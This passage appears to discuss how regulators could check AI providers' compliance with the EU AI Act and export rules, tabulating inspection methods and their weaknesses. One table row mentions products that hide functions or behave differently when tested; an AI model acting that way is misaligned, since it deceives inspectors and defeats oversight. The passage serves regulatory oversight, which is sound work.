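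If thirty random checks find no violations, the authority can rule out only a violation rate above roughly 10%, and only if its tests are reliable. It could add up the results over five years, but the products would change in the meantime. Five countries with similar markets could instead pool their samples and have 150 results after one year. A sub-group of the AI Board already has the job of coordinating market surveillance, so it could agree on a common method.

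### Which method for which gap

The remaining choice is what to do in each check, which depends on the kind of discrepancy the inspector suspects:

| Method | Gap it can find | Access it needs | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing documents | The provider describes another use elsewhere | Public materials and customers' copies | Careful companies leave no contradiction |
| Reviewing the Article 6(3) assessment | The system does more than the exemption allows | The provider's written assessment | Providers that claim to be outside Annex III need not write one |
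| Buying and testing the product | The product performs an undeclared function | A covert customer account | The product may hide functions or behave differently in tests |
| Examining prompts, settings and training data | The provider built the product for another use | The provider's internal records | Legal disputes over access |
| Sampling usage logs | Customers use the product for something else | Logs held by the provider or deployer | Missing logs, and false alarms when the use is rare |
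| Inspecting customers' records | The output influences real decisions | Deployers' files and staff | Slow, and customers may have something to hide |
| Visiting a data centre | Exported chips are missing or idle | The foreign company's consent | The officer cannot see what the chips compute |
| Timing a chip's replies | The chip is not where the exporter declared | The chipmaker, the operator and nearby servers | Stolen keys, and chips that never reply |
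| Measuring power use or chip activity | The chips do a different type of work | Protected sensors or signed readings | The same work can serve a hospital or an army |
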